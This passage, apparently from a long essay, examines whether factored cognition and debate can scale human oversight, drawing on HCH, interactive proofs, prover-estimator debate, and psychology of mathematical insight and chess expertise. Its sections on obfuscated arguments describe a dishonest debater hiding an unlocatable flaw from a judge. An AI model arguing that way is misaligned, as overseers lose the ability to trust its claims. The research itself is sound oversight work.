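Splitting a search this way can also take far more work. Suppose each branch needs one unit of work of its own, plus the results of all the earlier branches. Without a shared notebook, the second branch has to rerun the first and takes 2 units, the third reruns both and takes 4, and the work keeps doubling. Twenty branches take about a million units in total and 100 take about 10^30, compared with 20 and 100 units with a shared notebook.

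Christiano accepted this inefficiency because nobody runs the whole tree in his scheme (a reply discussed in a later section). During training, only a few workers run at a time, and the trained model does the work of all the others.

In the 16-step example, a model X can serve as the missing memory. One could train X on questions about single steps, then use it to answer two-step questions, train it on those answers, and repeat for four, eight and sixteen steps. Each new question would take about two million calls to X, one pair for every midpoint, instead of a tree of 2^84 checks. But from a small sample of the 2^40 pairs of states, X would have to learn which states connect. Christiano and colleagues' shuffling task was easier in this respect, because each random shuffle involved at most 64 items. The model therefore received every individual move as input and only had to learn a general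 way of combining them. A full table of which states connect would be far too long to supply this way. X might learn the connections if they follow a simple rule, but if they are arbitrary, it would have to memorise about a trillion answers for each number of steps.

Another commenter thought that workers with 30 minutes each would be much more constrained than workers with a week. If it takes a day or two to learn what others have discovered, someone with a week has several days left to add to it, but someone with half an hour would never catch up. A group of 30-minute workers would therefore have to divide the knowledge itself among its members.

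Christiano thought that one person might be responsible for part of a theory and another for the rest, without either understanding the whole. He asked for examples of knowledge that couldn't be divided like this. Yudkowsky had once suggested calculus, but Christiano argued that people can distribute anything they can formalise. He thought intuition only lets them reach quickly what formal steps would reach slowly. He may be right, but the difference in speed can be enormous. In the 16-step example, it is the difference between a million states and 2·10^25 checks.

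### What pointers and external memory restore

A pointer is a short label for a longer text stored elsewhere, like a page reference. In the version that Hubinger calls strong HCH, messages can contain pointers to texts of any length, and those texts can contain more pointers. The copies simulating a Turing machine no longer have to pass the tape around. They store it as a chain of linked pieces, and each copy reads only the piece it needs. Hubinger proved that this version can solve every problem a computer can solve given unlimited time and memory.

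With pointers, the workers in the 16-step example can also keep a list of visited states. They can store it as a tree with 20 levels of forks, one for each bit. To check whether a state is on the list, a worker follows the branch for its first bit, then its second, and so on. If the state is new, she adds it and gives the next worker pointers to the updated list and to the states that still need exploring. With ten steps available from each state, the whole search takes about 200 million lookups, and no worker has to read more than a small piece of the list at once.

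Workers who see only a few dozen bits at a time can search the space in almost as few steps as one person with a perfect memory, as long as they can leave records for each other. The context limit was therefore not what made the search take so much work. The workers have to go one after another, because each needs the previous worker's list. Christiano's early designs for amplification also included a large external memory that workers could read, write and run programs on, and he noted that many workers could use it in parallel.

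Pointers and external memory don't shrink a space of 10^602 states or give any worker an understanding of what the records mean. In 2016 Christiano considered a group that has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, although each member has only one day and has never encountered calculus. The group could store as much text as it liked, but perhaps no member could understand the theory within a day. In that case the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that explained the theory correctly. Christiano called this a hard problem, and he thought the most interesting obstacle to amplification was working with concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand.

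## Interactive proofs and the work they leave to the prover

The workers in the previous section could ask only copies of themselves. Complexity theorists also study what a weak worker can do with a much stronger helper whom she has no reason to trust. In an interactive proof, the helper (the prover) makes a claim, and the worker (the verifier) asks questions about it and then accepts or rejects. An honest prover must be able to convince her of a true claim, and no prover, however powerful, can convince her of a false one except with small probability. The verifier picks her questions at random, so a dishonest prover can't prepare for them.

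### Checking a sum at random points

A prover might claim that exactly two of the eight ways to assign true and false satisfy the formula from the earlier sections, "(x or y) and (not-x or z) and (not-y or not-z)". Anyone can check this by trying all eight, but nobody could try every assignment for a formula with 300 variables, and listing two that work wouldn't show that there isn't a third.

The sum-check protocol starts by turning the formula into a polynomial. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The other clauses become 1 − x + xz and 1 − yz, and multiplying all three gives

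g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz)(1 − yz).

The number of choices that work is the sum of g over all eight combinations of zeros and ones, so the prover is claiming that this sum is 2. Both parties calculate modulo a prime such as 1,009, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by it. (The numbers below are small enough for this to make no difference.) The protocol then removes one variable at a time:

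1. The prover adds up g over the four choices of y and z, leaving x open, and sends the result, g₁(x) = 1 + x − x². The verifier computes g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 2, which matches the claim. She picks a random number, say 3, and works out g₁(3) = −5. The prover must now show that g(3, y, z) adds up to −5.
2. The prover sends the sum over z alone, g₂(y) = 2y² − y − 3. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = −5, picks 4 at random, and gets g₂(4) = 25.
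3. The prover sends g₃(z) = 60z² − 55z + 10. The verifier checks that g₃(0) + g₃(1) = 25, picks 2, and gets g₃(2) = 140.
4. The verifier puts x = 3, y = 4 and z = 2 into g herself. She gets (−5)(4)(−7) = 140 and accepts.

A prover who claims that three choices work can't send the true g₁, because its two values add up to 2, so it must send a different quadratic, such as 1 + 2x − x². Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the probability that the verifier's random number is one of those points is at most 2/1,009. If she picks 3 again, the prover's quadratic gives −2 but the true value is −5, so the prover must defend another false claim in the next round. Over three rounds, its chance of escaping detection is below 0.6%, and a larger prime makes that chance smaller.

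With 300 variables, the verifier does 300 rounds of simple arithmetic on numbers of about 90 digits. The prover's first message is a sum over 2^299 assignments. The conversation doesn't help the prover compute that sum, because the verifier contributes only random numbers.

Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. One problem in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win in a game like Go with a limit on the number of turns. The verifier can check a claim about who wins in polynomial time without seeing a complete winning strategy, which would be far too long to read. But a prover with unlimited computing power must already have worked out who wins.

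### Human judges and black boxes

In the second step of the example, the verifier set x = 3 in g, although x stands for something that is either true or false. She could do this because g is a written formula. If one of the clauses were "a careful reader would accept this paragraph", the two parties could ask a reader and get a yes or a no, but the reader could not give a value for x = 3.

Theorists call a source like this a black box or an oracle, because it answers questions but nobody can see how. A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party can consult the same black box. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out. Irving and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute concluded that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because human judges are black boxes. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026)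 explains why a single prover is not always enough. If a computation consults a black box with random answers many times, and its result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check every answer herself.

The rule is no obstacle for a fully formal proof, because the checking procedure is a written program. But it matters for a proof in ordinary prose, where a step passes if a mathematician finds it convincing.

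Debate avoids the problem by adding a second prover. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer in polynomially many steps, and this result does relativise. One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 32 primes below 128, when there are 31. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says that 18 are below 64, which is right, and that 14 are between 64 and 127, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half, and she divides it again. After seven divisions she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 119 is prime, and the judge finds that 119 = 7 × 17.

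The full argument for the count is a tree with 128 numbers at the bottom, and the judge follows one path through it. To choose that path, Bob needed to know the true count in every range along the way. For numbers of up to 200 bits, the judge would follow 200 divisions and test one number. The debaters would need about 2^100 steps (roughly 10^30) with the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite. Irving and colleagues allow the debaters unlimited computing power, and call the theorem an analogy because they don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. Weak HCH can also solve PSPACE problems, but its workers have to do the searching themselves.

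*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read surprisingly few bits. Suppose the question is what a circuit of about a million logic gates outputs. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number (20 bits) and the values of the gate and its two inputs (3 bits), for a total of 23 bits. In general, a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE. These debaters are all-powerful too, and they may write far more than the judge reads.

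### How much the prover must know

Nobody can train a prover with unlimited power, so it matters how much power the protocols need. Anyone who can decide whether formulas are satisfiable can also prove that one is, because a series of yes-or-no answers leads to a satisfying assignment, as the previous section described. Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser showed in 1994 that the same is probably not true of every problem in NP. Under an unproven but plausible assumption about doubly exponential running times, they constructed a problem in NP for which the ability to answer every yes-or-no question isn't enough to find certificates quickly. Under a similar assumption, they found problems for which convincing a verifier that the answer is "yes" is harder than deciding that it is, even if the verifier may ask questions. They built these problems specifically to show this, so we can't infer from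 them how often mathematicians face the same difficulty.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to limit the honest debater's work. They considered a computation of T steps, some of which ask for a human judgement, and proved that a debate can settle its result with the following costs:

- The honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, only slightly more than running the computation takes.
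- The judge needs time proportional to l log T, where l is the length of one question to a human.
- The number of human judgements is a constant, however large T is.

A dishonest debater loses even with unlimited time. In the protocol, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to a step, and the judge checks that step. This relies on cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't communicate to make their answers match. In a version without cross-examination, Alice states what the computation looks like halfway through, and Bob chooses a half to dispute. This is Savitch's recursion again, with Alice naming the midpoints. In the 16-step example from the previous section, she would name four midpoints and the judge would check a single step. But Alice can only name the midpoints if she already has the derivation.

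The theorem for problems whose solutions somebody has to find covers every problem in NP, with human judgement as the black box, and gives nearly the same resource bounds "given a witness w". The witness is the certificate that the solution is right. The prover has to find it, and the theorem doesn't count the time that takes. In an example from the paper, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the witness is a research plan with a justification for each step. If the task is to prove a theorem, the witness is the proof. Slides that Brown-Cohen and colleagues made for the paper give its motivation as "It is easier to verify a solution than to find one", and the protocol takes advantage of that gap.

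The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict very accurately what a human would say to any question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate real systems. Human judges also disagree with each other, so another version of the theorem treats each judgement as random. This version depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to the individual judgements. If the chance of a "yes" to each question shifts by one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by at most about K points. The number of human judgements grows with K², and K can be as large as T.

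The judge may need many opinions even when the number is constant. In the published protocol, the judge settles a disputed step by collecting 192 · (150K)² · log 100 opinions about it, or about 20 million for K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, and that version has different constants.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

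These protocols require Alice to write out the full argument in a form that people could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be completely infeasible, even when there is a short version that an AI system could judge. Alice could instead begin with a summary and expand only the part Bob disputes, as in the prime-counting debate, but this works only if Bob knows which part to dispute.

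In 2020, after running many debates between people, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains a flaw, and neither side can find it. The standard example uses factoring. Let N be the product of two secret 1,000-digit primes. Alice claims that N is prime. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that N has factors but doesn't reveal them. Alice then divides the 1,000-digit numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor of N. At least one of these ten claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which. If he guesses, she divides that range into ten more, and he would need about a thousand lucky guesses in a row to reach a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so Bob can't find the false claim by watching her for signs of a lie.

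In this example Bob could show the judge the test. He would have no such test to show if his only reason for doubt were that arguments of this kind usually turn out to be wrong. The judge can't side with him whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any long, correct argument.

This challenges premise 1 of the argument against amplification, that workers under a context limit can check a written proof between them. The premise still holds for a formal proof written out in full, because whichever worker gets a bad line will see that it doesn't follow. Alice's argument about N is not written out in full. Its lowest level would have about 10^1000 lines, and she gives only the first few levels. Ordinary mathematical papers are in between, since they leave out steps the author considers routine. A worker who has to judge "it follows easily that"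 may be in Bob's position, especially if the missing argument is long.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They split that subclaim in the same way, and repeat the process until they reach a small question that a human settles. When Alice correctly identifies the direction of an error, she earns points in proportion to its size.

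Suppose Alice has hidden one flaw among ten subclaims and nobody can tell where it is. Bob can rate each subclaim 90% likely to be true and still be certain that they are not all true, so he rejects her conclusion. Whichever subclaim she challenges is probably true, in which case his estimate was only ten points too low. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice earns very little because she can't show where he is wrong.

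The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of rounds, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to small errors.

- If Alice's argument is sensitive by no more than ρ and she can answer every subquestion in it correctly, honest play earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the fraction of questions that she answers correctly and η is as small as one likes.

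An Alice who often gives wrong answers therefore earns less than an honest one. Bob doesn't have to be much more powerful than she is when each round has few subclaims, but the power he needs grows exponentially with their number. With q subclaims per round and questions of n bits, he needs a circuit of size proportional to q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², which can consult Alice's model at every gate. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The theorem establishes only that such a Bob exists. The proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain, so training would have to find him some other way.

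An argument has sensitivity ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this ρ-stability. Their example is a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are. An earlier version of the paper defined ρ-stability differently and had an error in the main theorem, which three of the current authors found and fixed.

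Proofs are much more sensitive to error, because a single false lemma invalidates the proof that depends on it. If a theorem depends on q lemmas, then in the worst case the lemmas fail on separate occasions, so their chances of error add up and ρ equals q, its largest possible value. The number of debates needed before training produces a useful signal grows like ρ^d. If the debaters split a proof of a million steps in half 20 times, ρ^d is 2^20, so they would need about as many debates as the proof has steps.

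The protocol rejects a correct argument if Alice has only an unstable way of splitting it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats this as a limit on usefulness and not on safety, since the protocol then returns no answer instead of a false one. That may be acceptable for a safety case, but it is less acceptable to a mathematician whose correct proof keeps getting rejected.

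Work on single provers has a similar condition. Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a fraction ε of the human answers change. Against a cheating prover with limited computing power, the verifier then needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε. If the result can withstand errors in 1% of the answers, that is on the order of a hundred judgements. But if people judge each of a million steps in a proof and a single bad step spoils it, ε is below one in a million, and spot checks don't reduce the number of human judgements needed.

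Formal proofs have a way around this. The PCP theorem, from the 1990s, gives a method of rewriting a proof so that any flaw shows up throughout it, and a checker who reads just three randomly chosen bits has some chance of noticing. The prover still needs a proof to rewrite, and this theorem, too, fails when the steps depend on a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might have debaters supply Lean proofs of mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. The mathematical part of the check would then be exact, but the prover would have to find formal proofs as well as informal ones.

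## Mathematicians' reports of sudden insight, and experiments on it

Debate protocols leave finding the proof to the prover. Mathematicians who have described how they found a proof often report that the decisive idea came suddenly and complete, after they had stopped working on the problem. If discovery works like that, it is hard to see which part of it they could have delegated.

### Poincaré and the omnibus

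The best-known report is by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. In *L'Invention Mathématique* (1908), he looked back nearly thirty years to his work on what he called Fuchsian functions. These functions repeat, as the sine function does when you add 2π to its input, but in a more complicated way. A Fuchsian function has the same value at z and at (az + b)/(cz + d), for a family of choices of the constants a, b, c and d.

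Poincaré spent a fortnight trying to prove that the functions he later called Fuchsian could not exist. Every day he sat at his table for an hour or two and tried a great many combinations without success. One evening he drank black coffee, which was not his habit, and couldn't sleep. He felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together, and by morning he had established that one class of these functions did exist. He then deliberately set out to write the functions as a quotient of two series, guided by an analogy with an older family, the elliptic functions.

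Poincaré then left Caen, where he was living, for a geological excursion, and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, it came to him that the transformations he had used to define Fuchsian functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He had no time to verify this but felt perfectly certain, and he checked it when he got home.

The main check is short in modern notation. In one model of non-Euclidean geometry, every point lies above a horizontal line, and the length of a tiny segment is its ordinary length divided by its height above the line. If a, b, c and d are real and ad − bc = 1, the transformation divides both the ordinary length and the height by |cz + d|², so the non-Euclidean length stays the same. Someone who had never heard of Fuchsian functions could confirm this with a little calculus, once somebody had suggested comparing the two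 subjects.

Two more ideas in the same work came to Poincaré suddenly, one during a walk by the sea and one in the street during his military service. He thought they came from unconscious work, in which the mind forms many combinations of the ideas that deliberate effort has selected and set moving. Only a few combinations reach consciousness. He thought that a sense of mathematical beauty selects them, and that the most useful combinations are also the most beautiful. As evidence, he mentioned that when one of his sudden ideas proved false, it would usually have been elegant if true. He also thought that sudden insight can provide a starting point for a long calculation but never its result.

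On this theory a sudden insight can be divided into parts, because it is the last step of a large search and the only step the mathematician notices. Poincaré described creation as recognising a kinship between known facts that people had wrongly thought unrelated. A mathematician who knows 10,000 facts has about 50 million pairs to consider, and in principle a different worker could check each pair for a connection. At 15 minutes a pair, that would take 12.5 million hours, whereas Poincaré needed a few weeks. The workers would also have to understand both subjects, and both facts would have to be written down, but Poincaré had only recently worked out for himself one of the two facts he connected at Coutances.

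### How Hadamard collected his evidence

Jacques Hadamard, another French mathematician, built on Poincaré's account in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945). He divided discovery into the four stages that the psychologist Graham Wallas had proposed in 1926. In preparation, the mathematician works on the problem consciously. In incubation, she leaves it alone. In illumination, an idea arrives, and in verification, she consciously checks it and writes it out.

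Hadamard drew on a questionnaire that the journal *L'Enseignement Mathématique* had sent to mathematicians in the early 1900s, on his own inquiries among mathematicians in America, including a letter from Albert Einstein, and on his own memory. He recalled that once, when a noise woke him abruptly, he immediately had the solution to a problem he had long been working on. He complained that few first-rate mathematicians had answered the questionnaire and that it had not asked about failures. His own evidence has a similar weakness, since it consists largely of successful people remembering their successes, sometimes decades later, and they are less likely to record flashes of certainty that led nowhere.

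Most of the mathematicians Hadamard asked said they thought in vague images, not words. He described what he pictured when going through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which multiplies together the primes up to some number, say 11, and adds 1. The primes were a confused mass, their product was a point some distance away, and the product plus 1 was a second point just beyond the first. In HCH, Hadamard would have had to put this picture into words before asking a copy for help, because another worker could not use the picture itself.

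### Verifying a proof and understanding it

In 1908 Poincaré also asked whether understanding a proof means checking that each step is correct. He thought it does for some people, but that most also want to know why the steps come in one order and not another. In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris turn this idea into a definition, by which a person understands a proof if she can reconstruct the plan behind it.

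A plan in their sense is a tree with the intention to prove the theorem at the top. Each intention leads to narrower ones until only single inferences remain. One of their examples is the proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. The prover decides to treat even and odd n separately, then writes n as 2k in the first case and 2k + 1 in the second. To understand the proof, a reader has to recover this tree and reproduce the reasoning that led from each intention to the ones below it.

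Such a plan looks much like a tree of questions in HCH, and "show that n² + 3n is even when n is odd" is a question that could be sent to a stranger. But a team of checkers can approve every inference without recovering the plan. Whoever builds the tree has to see in advance that treating even and odd n separately will make both cases easy. Hamami and Morris note that choosing a subplan often takes long and tedious trial and error, which the written proof doesn't record.

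### The Ramanujan argument

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who died in 1920, compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, and almost all have turned out to be correct. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Zhu uses his example to question a demanding version of HCH, one that is supposed to know, in effect, everything known by any AI system it oversees. Zhu imagines a theorem-proving system that reasons as Ramanujan did. Explicit verbal steps should be enough to check the system's results, as mathematicians have done for most of Ramanujan's. But Zhu sees no reason to think that such steps could reproduce the intuitions that led to the results, and he knows of no later mathematician who reasoned in Ramanujan's style. He adds that he may be wrong to assume that HCH must reproduce the intuitions at all.

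Rohin Shah put the argument more simply in a podcast interview, which Harth quotes in *Intuition*. He said that human geniuses have answered very hard questions immediately, and that their explanations of how they did it don't sound decomposable. He thought these flashes of insight would be the hard cases for factored cognition.

His example is a story about Ramanujan solving a puzzle. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, and the house numbers on either side of house x have the same sum. The task is to find n and x, given that n is from 50 to 500. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such puzzles. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to his mind.

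This particular puzzle is easy to take apart:

1. The two totals are equal exactly when x² = n(n + 1)/2.
2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 gives (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.
3. So (2n + 1)/(2x) is very close to √2.
4. The continued fraction for √2 produces the approximations 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second one, starting with 3/2, satisfies the equation in step 2.
5. The fraction 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the range.

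Somebody who had studied equations like the one in step 2 would recognise it and know to use a continued fraction. A group could find the one answer the puzzle asks for without this knowledge, because there are 451 possible values of n, and 451 workers could each take one and test whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. The results in Ramanujan's notebooks are much better evidence for the argument. As late as 2012, researchers were discovering that passing comments in his writings were deep results in number theory.

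The argument also conflates a limit on time with a limit on talent. If everyone in an HCH tree were a copy of Ramanujan, a flash of insight that took him a few seconds would easily fit into 15 minutes. The harder question is whether a great many people without his talent could make up for the lack of it. Harth points out that a tree can start with an expert, but that workers with little time can't add much to the skills they already have.

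A commenter on Zhu's post suggested that HCH might study the Ramanujan-like system, work out why its methods succeed and then use them. The commenter thought this could take an enormous amount of work, because HCH might have to disentangle a convoluted algorithm and invent new theory to explain it. Another commenter suggested that HCH could instead reject any computation that it can't understand within a fixed budget. That might be safer, but it would discard the very results that make a Ramanujan-like system useful.

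### Feelings of warmth

Anecdotes can't show whether the feeling of suddenness is accurate, so psychologists have tried to measure it while people work. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, asked people to mark how close they felt to a solution every 15 seconds, on a line from "cold" to "hot". Some problems were classic insight puzzles. In one, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, and the solver has to work out when they cover half of it (day 59). The others were problems people usually solve in steps.

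In the first experiment, which had 19 usable participants, warmth rose more gradually on the step-by-step problems. The second compared insight puzzles with exercises from a high-school algebra book, and 39 students gave usable ratings. Metcalfe and Wiebe summarised each student's ratings with a gamma correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.35 in the second experiment, which means that if you pick one puzzle and one exercise that a student solved, warmth rose more steeply on the exercise about two times in three.

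Students were also poor judges of which insight puzzles they would solve. They ranked the problems beforehand, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.40 with their results for algebra but only 0.08 for the insight puzzles, which is indistinguishable from chance. They expected to solve 59% of the puzzles but solved 34%. The success rate of the whole group predicted a student's results on the puzzles far better, with a correlation of 0.77.

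The warmth result warrants caution. Metcalfe and Wiebe felt free to leave out puzzles that earlier participants called "grind-out-the-solution" problems, so they partly selected the puzzles for the feeling they were testing. They also looked for puzzles that required little work beyond one critical idea. If a problem has only one hard step, nobody can feel halfway through it, whatever kind of thinking the step involves. At least one later experiment, in which participants judged for themselves which solutions had come by insight, found no difference in warmth.

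If the result holds for harder problems, it would make a search harder to divide. Whoever assigns the work has to decide which approaches deserve more of it, and the obvious guide is reports of partial progress. Those reports would be nearly useless on problems where people feel no closer to a solution until the moment they find it.

### Setting a problem aside

Hadamard's second stage is easier to test, because experimenters can interrupt some people and not others. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined the existing experiments and found that breaks help, more so on tasks that require many different ideas than on insight puzzles. A later analysis by Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, used 195 results from 52 studies and found an average effect of 0.393 standard deviations, which means the average person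 who takes a break does better than about 65% of those who don't. This gain is useful, but much more modest than the sudden insight Poincaré reported at Coutances.

Breaks might help because the mind goes on working unconsciously, as Poincaré thought. Or people might return to the problem consciously now and then, or forget the misleading ideas they started with. Sio and Ormerod's other findings don't settle the matter. Demanding tasks during the break reduced the benefit, as one would expect if the problem still needed some attention. But on verbal insight puzzles, an undemanding task helped more than rest did, even though people at rest have the most opportunity to think about the problem deliberately.

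For factored cognition, why breaks help matters more than how much they help. If breaks help by making people forget, HCH already has the benefit, because every copy starts fresh. If they help because the mind keeps working on material it has absorbed, a worker with 15 minutes and no memory of earlier work benefits very little. Sio and Ormerod found that longer preparation made breaks more effective, which fits the second explanation better.

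### Mathematicians at the blackboard

Laboratory puzzles are very different from mathematics. In *Mathematical insights as novel connections*, Tabatabaeian, Deluna and colleagues (2022) studied recordings of six people finishing PhDs in mathematics as they worked alone at blackboards, thinking aloud. The problems came from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, in which the median score is usually zero or one out of 120. One problem was to prove that any twelve numbers between 1 and 12 include three that are the side lengths of an acute triangle.

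The short proof starts by putting the numbers in increasing order. Three lengths a ≤ b ≤ c form an acute triangle exactly when c² < a² + b². If no three of the numbers do, then each square from the third on is at least the sum of the two before it. The first two squares are greater than 1, so the third is greater than 2, the fourth greater than 3, the fifth greater than 5, and the twelfth greater than 144. The largest number is then greater than 12, which is impossible. A different person could check each comparison, but somebody has to think of working through the squares in order.

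The twelve sessions lasted just over four hours, and the mathematicians announced 24 insights, with exclamations such as "aha" or "oh, I see". Tabatabaeian, O’bi and colleagues (2025), in *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, looked for signs that an insight was coming. Coders recorded 4,653 moves of a mathematician's attention from one drawing or formula to another. The researchers then calculated the surprisal of each move, −log₂ P, where P is the probability of the move given what the mathematician had done in the previous minute. An expected move scores close to 0, and a move with a probability of one in eight scores 3.

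Surprisal averaged 1.23 just before an insight and 1.07 at other times, and it began to rise more than two minutes beforehand. One mathematician had drawn a line to represent an interval of numbers and usually looked from it to a nearby list. About thirty seconds before an insight, she looked instead at a triangle on the far side of the board, a move with a surprisal of 3.16. The 2022 paper also found that before an insight, people added less to the board and were connecting things they had already written. About 3.5% of their moves in the minute before an insight created something new, compared with 7.4% at other times.

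So a detectable but small change preceded the insights. An average surprisal of 1.07 corresponds to a typical move with a probability of about 48%, and 1.23 to one of about 43%. That difference is too small to predict a particular insight. The recordings also don't show what caused the change. Tabatabaeian and colleagues suggest that mathematicians may have become frustrated and less attached to their first ideas, or deliberately started looking for new connections. It is also possible that the moves across the board produced the insights.

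A worker who could see only the interval, or only the triangle, could not have connected them. But both were on one blackboard, and the sessions averaged about 20 minutes, close to the limit in Ought's thought experiment. So these insights happened within something like a single worker's task, and they provide little evidence about ideas that need weeks of preparation.

### Whether insight is a special process

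Some psychologists think that insight depends on unconscious processes that ordinary problem solving doesn't use. Others, most prominently Robert Weisberg, think that insight is ordinary search with an unusual feeling at the end. Kiyokawa and Dienes, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving* (2020), call these the special-process and business-as-usual views.

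Weisberg and his colleague Joseph Alba argued in 1981 that there was no evidence for a special process. A popular theory held that people fail at certain puzzles because they make a mistaken assumption, and that the solution follows once they drop it. One of these puzzles asks for four connected straight lines through nine dots arranged in a square, which is possible only if the lines extend outside the square. Weisberg and Alba told people this supposed insight, but some still failed to solve the puzzle. Defenders of insight replied that the puzzle also requires other kinds of thinking, so a hint about one part needn't be enough. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that the solution has several parts and that one person can supply one of them to another.

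The best evidence for a special process may be an experiment by Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993). They reported that people solved fewer insight problems when they had to put their thinking into words, but did no worse on analytical problems. If this is right, it is a problem for factored cognition, whose workers must put everything they pass on into words. Kiyokawa and Dienes point out that it is methodologically difficult to decide whether the effect is present. The blackboard mathematicians kept having insights while they talked, though nobody knows whether they would have had more in silence.

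People's sudden solutions also tend to be right more often than their gradual ones. *Gestalt’s Perspective on Insight* (2023) reviews evidence for this from anagrams, word puzzles, line drawings and magic tricks. But ordinary search could produce the same pattern if people who can't finish a search gradually convince themselves that a guess is right. In an earlier study by Metcalfe, people's ratings of how close they felt to a solution rose more steadily before wrong answers than before right ones.

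### Steps that nobody sees

These experiments show that people can't report the steps that lead to an insight, but not that the insight happens in a single step. People can't report the steps of much more ordinary thinking either. Harth gives the example of catching a ball. The brain must do something that approximates Newtonian physics, but the catcher has no access to the calculation. Nobody calls this intuition, because nobody expects the catcher to explain it. Harth suggests that people use the word when they can't explain a result afterwards but feel that they should be able to. Someone who immediately feels that a conjecture is true, and finds a short proof two minutes later, will give the proof as their reason from then on, even though they believed the conjecture before they had the proof.

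An experiment on learning supports the idea that people have little access to such processes. In *Now I Get It!*, Barot, Chevalier and colleagues (2024) taught 56 people which lines count as straight on a sphere, then tested them on other surfaces such as cones and cubes. The 34 who reported a "Eureka" moment were better than the rest at recognising counterintuitive straight lines. Participants' confidence in their own understanding was associated with a different pattern of results, so Barot and colleagues concluded that Eureka moments and confidence come from at least partly separate processes. Participants described their Eureka moments only after taking the tests, so some may have inferred a moment of insight from how well they thought they had done.

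Hidden steps might still be impossible to divide among people. What happens in the second before someone catches a ball certainly has parts, but they may depend on each other so closely that a group exchanging written questions could never carry them out in time, or at all. Introspection can't help with this, because it reveals neither the parts nor how much information each one requires about the others.

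Harth thinks his view of intuition is closer to an argument against factored cognition than a defence of it. If all thinking is mostly hidden, every worker in the tree does something that nobody can split further, however small the task. Ramanujan differed from other people in how much he could do in one such step.

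## Expert pattern recognition as a skill that may not divide

Psychologists have measured steps of this kind most thoroughly in chess players. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players think about a move. The masters considered better moves, but they didn't consider more of them or look further ahead. A memory test showed a much clearer difference. De Groot showed players an unfamiliar position from a master game for a few seconds, then asked them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters correctly placed about 93% of the roughly 25 pieces, and good amateurs about half.

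### Chunks

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner, who saw each position for five seconds. With positions from the middle of real games, the master replaced about 16 pieces, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon shuffled the pieces at random, all three players replaced only two or three, and the master did slightly worse than the beginner. The master's memory seemed ordinary except when the position made sense as chess.

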